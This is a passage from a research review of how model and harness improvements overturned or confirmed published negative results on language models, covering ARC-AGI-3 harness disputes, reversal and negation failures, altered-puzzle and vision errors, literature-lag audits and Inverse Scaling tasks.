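| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Modified Standard | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Modified Standard | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Gemini came close to its Provider Adapter score without seeing its earlier reasoning when it had summaries and an invitation to take notes. It did much worse without that invitation, and sending back the reasoning more than made up the loss. The score seems to depend on whether the model still has its earlier conclusions in some form. Saved reasoning preserves them automatically, but good notes and summaries can have much the same effect.

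The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. Each average uses one counted run from each of four games, and Lencevicius chose games on which the two official harnesses were already known to differ widely. In one game, two runs with the same Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. Replacing one disputed run would raise the 36.3 in the third row to 49.7. ARC Prize's published runs on all 25 public games give stronger evidence that a gap exists. In those runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished no game with the Standard harness and nine with the Provider Adapter.

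### General settings and harnesses built for the games

ARC Prize first responded to OpenAI that it uses one standard approach for official scores, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two sides disagreed over whether this approach had been equally fair to every provider. ARC Prize might have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude.

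Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, then ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if developers had not made them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user could turn them on. He conceded that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. Saved reasoning and compaction are legitimate by that standard.

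ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses because their designers may supply the intelligence that the benchmark is meant to measure. As an extreme case, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write code to search its history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents this as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses do not transfer.

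Models scored much higher across the whole public set in later harnesses. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness with a Python workspace and persistent memory, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. *Schema* (2026) has models build a runnable program of each game's rules and plan with it. Its four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with this method. The paper concludes that leading models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments".

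That conclusion is reasonable for the public games, since the harness still needed a model to discover each game's rules. But anyone can study those games while designing a harness, so high scores on them do not resolve ARC Prize's objection about transfer. The 2026 ARC Prize contest is a better test because it scores entries on games that contestants cannot see. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. Frieder scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model that kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It did not train on the test games, though one of the selected entries loaded weights from earlier reinforcement learning partway through.

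By December, harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 could work on unseen games of the same kind, which the early Duke result had made seem unlikely. These scores do not show that the harnesses would help with anything else, so Chollet's line still makes sense for a benchmark of general intelligence. But a custom harness is useful evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, as long as the harness contains no solutions and the tester credits the result to the model and harness together.

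### Astra with both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs on the semi-private games for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
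|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores without and with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When effort was the same, the adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. It also cost less at every level. ARC Prize based each score on a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

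With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as it did at low reasoning effort. Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have worked out a rule privately and then lost it. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, and there was only one run at each setting, so the difference could be due to chance. But the result is consistent with Lencevicius's finding that models often fail to write down what they will need.

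More effort also helped Astra a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Because the Provider Adapter preserved its conclusions, Astra did not need to reason at length before each move. It also had less room to improve there, since its lowest score was 96.7%.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes were often compact. In one game, it recorded a sequence of changes to two mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A harness has to preserve this sort of information, which Astra could write down without any knowledge of the game in its prompt.

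### How much came from the model?

Astra's Standard score alone rules out the harness as the explanation for most of the rise since spring, although Constantin (2026) credited the result to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The table compares the three OpenAI models, with a dash where no matching score is available.

| Model | Standard, semi-private | Provider's settings, semi-private | Standard, public | Provider's settings, public |
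|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | — | — |

On the semi-private games with the Standard harness, the score rose by about 7 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and by another 55 from Sol to Astra. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness then raised Astra's best score by 37 points. Most of the rise from 0.43% to 99.9% therefore came with the newer models, although Astra needed the Provider Adapter to reach that final score.

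The split between harness and model could look different if the harness had changed first. GPT-5.6 Sol has no semi-private score with OpenAI's settings. If those settings had tripled its score there too, it would have reached about 23%, and changing the model would then account for more than 75 points of the rise to Astra. But the settings might not help equally on different games. The effects of the harness and the model also depend on each other, since saving a model's conclusions helps only if they are useful.

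Even the Standard scores may not have come from identical conditions. The launch prompt included a note that models' replies would carry over. By late September, the Standard prompt had a more direct instruction: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". That change could have helped newer models take better notes. Astra's training may also have included games resembling ARC-AGI-3, in which case part of its advantage came from practice. Neither possibility makes the 55-point rise from Sol to Astra the kind of harness effect Constantin described.

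Other developers' models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November, followed by 100% for GPT-6.2. It does not say which harness produced each score, so the list cannot show how much of this progress came from the models.

### What the March result established

The launch scores are good evidence that the four models did very badly on the semi-private games when they had to rely on their visible replies. The Standard harness tests a model's ability to recognise what will matter later and write it down before it disappears. ARC Prize still considers this a fair demand and expects a future artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's 62.7% suggests that even a much stronger model doesn't always manage this.

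The scores did not establish that the models were unable to learn an unfamiliar game. In a counterexample from the launch paper itself, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a different harness and the same weights. But that was only one game, and none of the four launch models has a published score on the full semi-private set with saved reasoning and compaction. Those models might still have scored low with better settings, since tripling a score of 0.5% gives only 1.5%.

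The comparison with people was also less even than it looked. Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who worked out on the first level that a key rotates a bucket could remember it on the second, while a model in the Standard harness could use it there only if it had written it down.

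## Which failures survived better prompting?

Some failures persisted after testers added examples, asked for written steps, warned the model or gave it more room to reason. These failures are the most likely to reflect abilities the models lacked, although most of the studies tested models that are now several generations old. Later training reduced or removed several of the failures. Two kinds were still appearing in late 2026. Models sometimes answer the familiar version of an altered question, and they misread simple pictures.

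| Status in late 2026 | Failures |
|---|---|
| Largely fixed by later training | Obeying negated instructions, correcting one's own answers, recalling facts in reverse order (in research models), short planning puzzles |
| Fixed dependably only by tools | Exact calculation, counting and planning at any length |
| Still failing | Familiar questions with a changed detail, simple questions about pictures |

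### Failures that yielded to training

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, gave models opposite instructions about the same material. In one prompt they asked for an appropriate ending to a sentence, and in its negated version they asked for an inappropriate one. They used 300 items from each of nine datasets.

A model that ignores the negation picks the same option for the original prompt and the negated one. With two options, exactly one of those answers is right, so the model averages 50% across the two prompts however good it is at the original task. GPT-3 models of every size averaged about 50%. The larger ones did better on the original prompts and correspondingly worse on the negated ones.

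Jang and colleagues then tried several remedies. Models with extra training in following instructions still averaged about 50%. Adding up to eight solved examples to the prompt made little difference, except that the full GPT-3 improved on question answering. Training small models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on the original ones. The best method still scored 31.3 points lower than three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the questions. But Jang and colleagues did not try asking the models to write out their steps, so a better prompt might still have helped.

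Newer models seem to have overcome this weakness, though the evidence is indirect because the questions are not the ones from 2022. Kelly and colleagues used 40 families of mathematical and algorithmic questions, 13 of which require a model to obey a prohibition or a format rule that goes against its usual output. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% overall on their strictest measure, which counts a family only if all sixteen tries are right. Even if every miss fell among those 13 families, its score on them would be about 95%.

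Asking a model to check its own work also failed at first. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve GSM8K word problems, look for mistakes in its answers and then improve them. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Other wordings of the request did not help. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, but a user who needs the model's help doesn't have the correct answers.

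Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) changed this result through training. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded a Gemini model for improving between its first and second attempts. After this training, its second attempts at a set of hard mathematics problems were 4.4 points more accurate than its first.

Facts that a model has learned in only one direction are harder to reach by prompting. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

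Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts that always gave a person's name before the description. When asked who fitted the description, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. This is stronger evidence of a missing ability than wrong answers alone, as with Gwern's parity test. The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so the problem was in recalling it from training.

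*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that also training research models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact, largely removed the failure. If a model is already trained, a search tool can put the missing fact into the prompt. A current model's success with the Pfeiffer question would prove little, because the example became famous and many web pages now state the fact in both directions.

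### Long procedures and outside tools

Failures on planning puzzles persisted even when prompts spelled out a method. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Their prompts ranged from a general request for step-by-step reasoning to worked examples of a procedure for one narrow type of puzzle. The examples helped substantially only when they closely matched the test problem. Even then, accuracy fell as the number of blocks grew beyond the number in the examples, although the procedure works for any number.

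Reasoning models soon solved the shorter puzzles. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a standard Blocksworld set, but only 23.6% of larger puzzles that took at least 20 moves. A conventional planning program solves such puzzles without error.

Newer reasoning models can follow much longer procedures. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could follow chains of equivalences. At a problem size of 144, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong about 1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the stronger models tested without reasoning, was wrong about 22% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had an error rate that rose as the chains grew longer but stayed below 1%.

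As with the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates matter in long procedures. A model that gets 99.99% of steps right would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Better training can raise that accuracy, and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes, but a correct program carries out every step exactly. Exact work of unlimited length therefore belongs in the tools group, even though each new generation of models can do more of it unaided. The counting limits that Dai and Fan found probably belong there too.

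A tool helps only if the model uses it. Sato (2026) points out in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that a model may do a small multiplication itself instead of calling a calculator, and get it wrong.

### GPT-5.2 and the string 11000

Sato's paper is the best-known recent report of elementary failures in a leading model. Sato measures a "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which a model solves every problem of a given kind, by testing all the problems in order of size and stopping at the first size where the model makes an error. In the arithmetic test, Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer.

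| Task | Zero-error horizon | Example of an error at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Numbers up to 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity (0 for an even number of ones, 1 for odd) | 4 digits | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses | 10 characters | Five opening, then six closing | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Fewest colors for a network, with linked points in different colors | 4 points | Five points joined by four links | 2 | 3 |

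The multiplication and parity errors mean different things. To reach a horizon of 126 in multiplication, GPT-5.2 had to get all 15,876 products of two numbers from 1 to 126 right, which is strong evidence of skill. The next size adds 253 products, and its error on 127 × 82 was enough to end the run. In the parity test, it had to get only 30 strings right to reach its horizon, which is much weaker evidence. The horizon shows where errors begin but not how common they are beyond that point.

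The parity, multiplication and coloring errors also came from answers without written steps, so they do not show that the failures persist with better prompting. Written steps had already made parity much easier for older models in the coin-flip tests. Sato tested different wordings, but only for multiplication with the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, and all five asked only for the result. Even among these wordings, the horizon of the 14-billion-weight model varied from 26 to 43.

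The parentheses error is more persistent. In January 2026, Sato also asked GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version, the question through its web interface. After trying many variations, Sato found that it "often" judged the string wrongly, but did not give the number of attempts or a failure rate. A tendency to call every string balanced cannot explain the answer-only result, because GPT-5.2 had correctly judged all 2,046 shorter strings, only 64 of which are balanced. The tokenizer may have merged several parentheses into one token, but Sato did not test this.

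*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) partly tests whether the counting errors survive better prompting. It gave GPT-5.2 lists of 25 ones and zeros and asked whether ones were in the majority. The model's private reasoning was turned off, but it could write steps in its reply. In one published example, it responded to a plain prompt by stating a total of 13 ones without showing a count, and its answer was wrong. When another prompt told it to count the digits one at a time, it kept a running tally in one reply and refused to show the count in another, but answered correctly both times.

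These examples were selected, so they do not establish a success rate. They show that a prompt asking for steps may not produce any, so testers should check that the model wrote steps before reporting that written steps failed. A short program could solve all four of Sato's tasks at these sizes. But there is evidence only for the parentheses error persisting under stronger prompting, and without a failure rate, even that case is hard to place in one of the three groups.

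### Familiar questions with a changed detail

A model can do well on a familiar task and badly on a close variant of it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested this with altered versions of 11 tasks. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, the answer is 100. Adding and carrying work the same way in both bases, so a model that has learned the general method should do about equally well in each.

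GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals, sometimes falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues checked separately whether the models understood the changed rule, for instance by asking for the next whole number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the prompt explains few of its failures.

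Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt generally helped, but GPT-4 still did much worse on the altered versions of tasks than on the originals. For addition, Wu and colleagues also gave it up to 16 solved examples with written steps. The gap shrank at first but leveled off while still large in bases 9, 11 and 16. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out a prompt that would close it.

The errors suggest that familiarity mattered. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. GPT-4 also placed guitar chords more accurately with a common alternative tuning than with rarer ones. But some altered tasks may be inherently harder, so the size of the gap does not measure memorization alone.

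Early reasoning models had the same weakness with school problems. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. In one pair, the original problem describes two cars that start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and asks when they will meet. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. Each model tried every problem five times.

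Models might have treated the changed words as typing errors and answered the original problem instead. Yan and colleagues therefore told the models that the problem was correct and to follow its literal wording. In another test, they also included the original problem and its solution to make clear what had changed.

| Model | Original problems | Changed problems | Changed, with warning | Changed, with warning and original problem |
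|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 29.0% |

The warning recovered about a fifth of o1's loss, and adding the original problem raised that to about a third. Across all the models tested, the warning reduced the average loss only from 52 to 47 points. It also made some models so literal that they did worse on the original problems, where Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Inconsistency doesn't explain the failures either, since scores still dropped sharply when Yan and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the five tries was correct.

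Prompting helped most with problems that had no solution. GPT-4.5 identified only 13.1% of these as unsolvable at first, but 58.1% when the prompt included the warning and another unsolvable problem as an example. Much of its failure came from treating every question as answerable. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 3.1% to 11.3% with the same help.

The problems were meant to elicit the familiar answer, and Yan and colleagues note that brain teasers can trick people too. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary questions. But the models still failed after an explicit warning, which shows they were not just making a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

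Reasoning can make this kind of distraction worse. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a code in which words stood for digits and signs, then asked them to do sums written in it. The sum 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently recognized that they had to add. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did not, and o1 could reply to the sentence instead of working out the sum. This was a small demonstration, with five sums at each level of difficulty and ten repetitions.

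Models still made such mistakes in late 2026. Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. In 8% of them, the tested model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. About 9% of attempts were wrong, so these mistakes occurred in fewer than 1% of attempts. But most of the questions were not altered puzzles, so the failure rate on altered puzzles alone could be much higher. Training has probably made the problem rarer since early 2025, though the two sets of questions are too different to measure the change.

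### Misreading simple pictures

Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the same test. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). One question asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group had no steam rising from them. Many wrong answers were close, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list.

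Kelly and colleagues ran the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows Gemini 4 Carbon's score on their strictest measure.

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 points |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 points |

Extra reasoning may help so little with vision because it starts from what the model has already extracted from the picture. If the model has missed a mug, more reasoning won't necessarily help it notice the mug. On a text problem, by contrast, the model can write out intermediate results and check them.

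People and models found different kinds of questions hard. On the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%). On the final questions, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. Because the two pools differ, only the order of the categories is comparable.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models' perception. Its 2,876 short-answer questions, which people find easy, range from reading text in images to visual tracking. Because two separately built tests gave similar results, the weaknesses are less likely to be due to a few odd pictures.

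The evidence for a lasting visual weakness has gaps. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and used mostly AI-generated pictures. They also switched tools off, so their results do not show whether a model that could crop and enlarge parts of an image would do better. The best models are also improving, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 90.2% on the vision questions by the strictest measure, up from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

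### Unable or unreliable?

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes tasks a model fails outright from tasks on which it looks competent but is unstable. Repeated attempts can separate the two. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and used them to estimate the following rates.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
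|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

More reasoning made Astra almost perfectly consistent, shrinking the gap between its last two columns from 7.2 points to 0.4. But the share of questions it could answer at least once did not change, and it kept getting about 2% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had a gap of 31 points, so inconsistency accounted for a much larger share of its errors.

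A model may fail one question every time and still have the skill behind it. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with any question in a family of four, it usually had trouble with exactly one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 in 324 attempts at the other three combined. Reviewers had checked that the variant's answer was clear and that it followed the same logic as the others.

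GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82 may be a failure of this kind, since it came after thousands of correct products. A tester who tried only that product might conclude that GPT-5.2 could not multiply, even though it would have made no errors on a few hundred smaller products.

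## What fraction of published negative results held up?

Nobody knows what fraction held up, because no study seems to have taken a defined sample of published negative results and rerun each experiment with better elicitation. The closest evidence comes from audits of which models researchers tested and from a few fixed sets of tasks that other researchers later reran.

The fraction would also depend on how broadly one reads a negative result. GPT-3 did do poorly on three-digit addition with no examples in its prompt, but a prompt with 50 examples disproved the broader claim that it couldn't add three-digit numbers. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) defends the narrow kind of claim. It argues that failures are more informative than successes, since a model can succeed through an unintended shortcut, while a failure is "proof positive" that this model, in this setting,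 is a poor model of human cognition. That may be so, but a claim that narrow can hold up even if a different prompt would have worked, so a useful count has to test the broader claim that the model lacked the ability.

### How old the tested models were

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest audit, measures how far the models researchers tested lagged behind the best ones available. Its search of a scholarly database covered papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". In the September 2026 version, the search returned 112,303 papers. A language model kept 18,574 that had tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

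Gringras and Salahshoor then compared each paper's best model with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points with each later year of publication.

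The audit is good evidence that researchers usually test models behind the best available, but weak evidence of how far behind, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead shrinks the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay widens it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may differ from the others, since medical researchers gave the date far more often than researchers who tested coding.

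An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. News reports can spread such claims further. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study which found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2 by the time Axios wrote about it.

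Abstracts also leave out settings that could explain a failure. Of 1,044 papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on, and 21.2% stated it in the full text. Readers of most of these papers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had been able to work through the problem before it answered.

Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best than papers with positive conclusions. The data did not support this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. They also note that a conclusion is not necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not rerun any of the experiments, so their audit cannot show how many conclusions would change with a better model or prompt.

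A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), examined 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 to see whether their evidence had been updated. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Thirty-five of the 40 included a model family that already had a successor, and only three clearly included reruns of some tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the 40 for variety rather than at random, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. The audit recorded whether tests were rerun but not whether the new results agreed with the original ones.

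Bowman described the same lag in 2021, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Anyone who reviews the literature will therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones.

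Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered reading-comprehension passages in a way that misled models but not people. The score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the altered ones. Jia and Liang's finding remained true of the 2017 system, but later papers cited it as a fact about current systems.

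Researchers can also keep citing a failure after better prompting has overturned it. In 2025, Argyle and colleagues used counting the r's in "strawberry" as an example of a simple task that leading models could not do, although GPT-4o could already do it by listing the letters first.

Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model.

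### Reruns of whole sets

The closest thing to a rerun of a defined sample comes from software engineering. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide the necessary code and data, and only five of those were complete enough to run. None reproduced fully; two seemed to reproduce in part and three not at all. The sample was not limited to negative results, and the study tested whether the same procedure would give the same numbers, not whether a better prompt would give higher ones.

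*Humanity's First Exam* is a closed set of questions that at least one model on a panel got wrong at least once in four tries. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues then tested, 16 had come out after they finished collecting questions, and the best five got nearly all the questions right on a single try. Most of the recorded failures therefore did not carry over to the strongest newer models. The prompts stayed the same, so the improvement came from the models. But a single error in four tries was enough to count as a failure, so some of the earlier models may have been able to answer the questions, though not reliably.

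How this set was built also suggests how often the question itself is at fault. Kelly and colleagues had 251 question families in which at least three of four people had solved the starting question. Their audit removed 115 of them (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading trouble or variants that changed the task. Models had failed on questions in all of these families, though some of their errors may have been genuine anyway.

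### The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks

The best partial count of what prompting can do comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions. One of them, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". Another, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every task.

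In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) reran all 11 tasks on PaLM. Its largest version, with 540 billion weights, was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. With the contest's own prompts, scores kept falling as models grew on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. A larger model was enough to end the downward trend on seven of the 11. When the prompt included one solved example, the other four no longer showed a steady decline.

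But a score that stops falling can still be very low, so the trends do not show whether PaLM could do the tasks. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on the ten tasks scored that way. Each offers two options, so chance is 50%. The last two columns use the same example, first with only its answer and then with written steps.

| Task | 62 billion weights, contest prompt | 540 billion, contest prompt | 540 billion, one example | 540 billion, example with steps |
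|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA (negated questions) | 29.0% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Memo Trap (altered quotations) | 31.0% | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | 36.0% | 36.7% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
| Redefine (symbols with new meanings) | 56.7% | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a pattern) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Modus Tollens (a rule of logic) | 57.7% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 99.99% |
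| Sig Figs (rounding) | 26.8% | 59.9% | 72.8% | 32.5% |
| Hindsight Neglect (judging bets) | 44.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| Resisting Correction (copying errors exactly) | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 44.6% | 90.6% | 79.3% | 64.5% |

The first two columns show the effect of a larger model. Performance rose from below chance to above it on Sig Figs, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, and fell below chance on Redefine. The largest PaLM scored below chance on five of the ten tasks.

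The last three columns show the effect of prompting on one set of weights. An example with written steps raised scores on four of the five failed tasks to between 71% and 89%, while the fifth, Pattern Match Suppression, reached only about chance. Most of PaLM's apparent trouble with negation on NeQA disappeared once it wrote out steps. This result is especially useful because Jang and colleagues, who found in the same year that models ignored negation, had not tried written steps.

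The same kind of prompt lowered the scores on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. Some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. Software looked for an exact answer in PaLM's text when the prompt used written steps, but compared the probabilities of the two options for the other columns. The choice of example also affected scores. On Pattern Match Suppression, one fixed example without steps gave 0.2%, but a different random example for each question gave 24.4%.

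If we score each task by its best prompt, PaLM was clearly above chance on nine of the ten. One of the nine, Modus Tollens, is weak evidence of ability because the correct answer is always "yes". The smallest PaLM scored 100% on it with the contest prompt, probably by agreeing with everything. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results also inflates the scores, and a score above chance can still be poor. PaLM scored 71.4% on Redefine, far below the 100% agreement among people.

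This tally does not give a rate for negative results in general. The winners were the contest's most striking examples of larger models doing worse, and other failures may respond differently to prompting. The published tally also needed corrections because Wei and colleagues had accidentally swapped two sets of scores, and an error in the contest's data had made scores on Redefine seem to keep declining when the prompt included an example.

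A newer model can still fail with an old prompt. McKenzie and colleagues later received GPT-4 results on five of the tasks. The model did well on Into the Unknown, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. PaLM's 82.5% on Memo Trap suggests that anyone testing only newer models with the contest prompt would have missed the improvement possible with better prompting.

### Why famous reversals bias a tally

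Counting only well-known cases, such as "Let's think step by step" or ARC-AGI-3, would make negative results look less reliable than they are. A surprising reversal makes a good paper, but a researcher who tries ten prompts and confirms the original failure may not publish the result.

Suppose researchers retest 100 negative results, and better prompting overturns 20 of them. They publish 18 of the 20 reversals but only 12 of the 80 confirmations. A reader would find 30 published retests, 18 of them reversals, and might conclude that 60% of negative results are wrong when the true figure is 20%. Researchers also tend to retest the negative results they already doubt, which would raise the apparent rate further.

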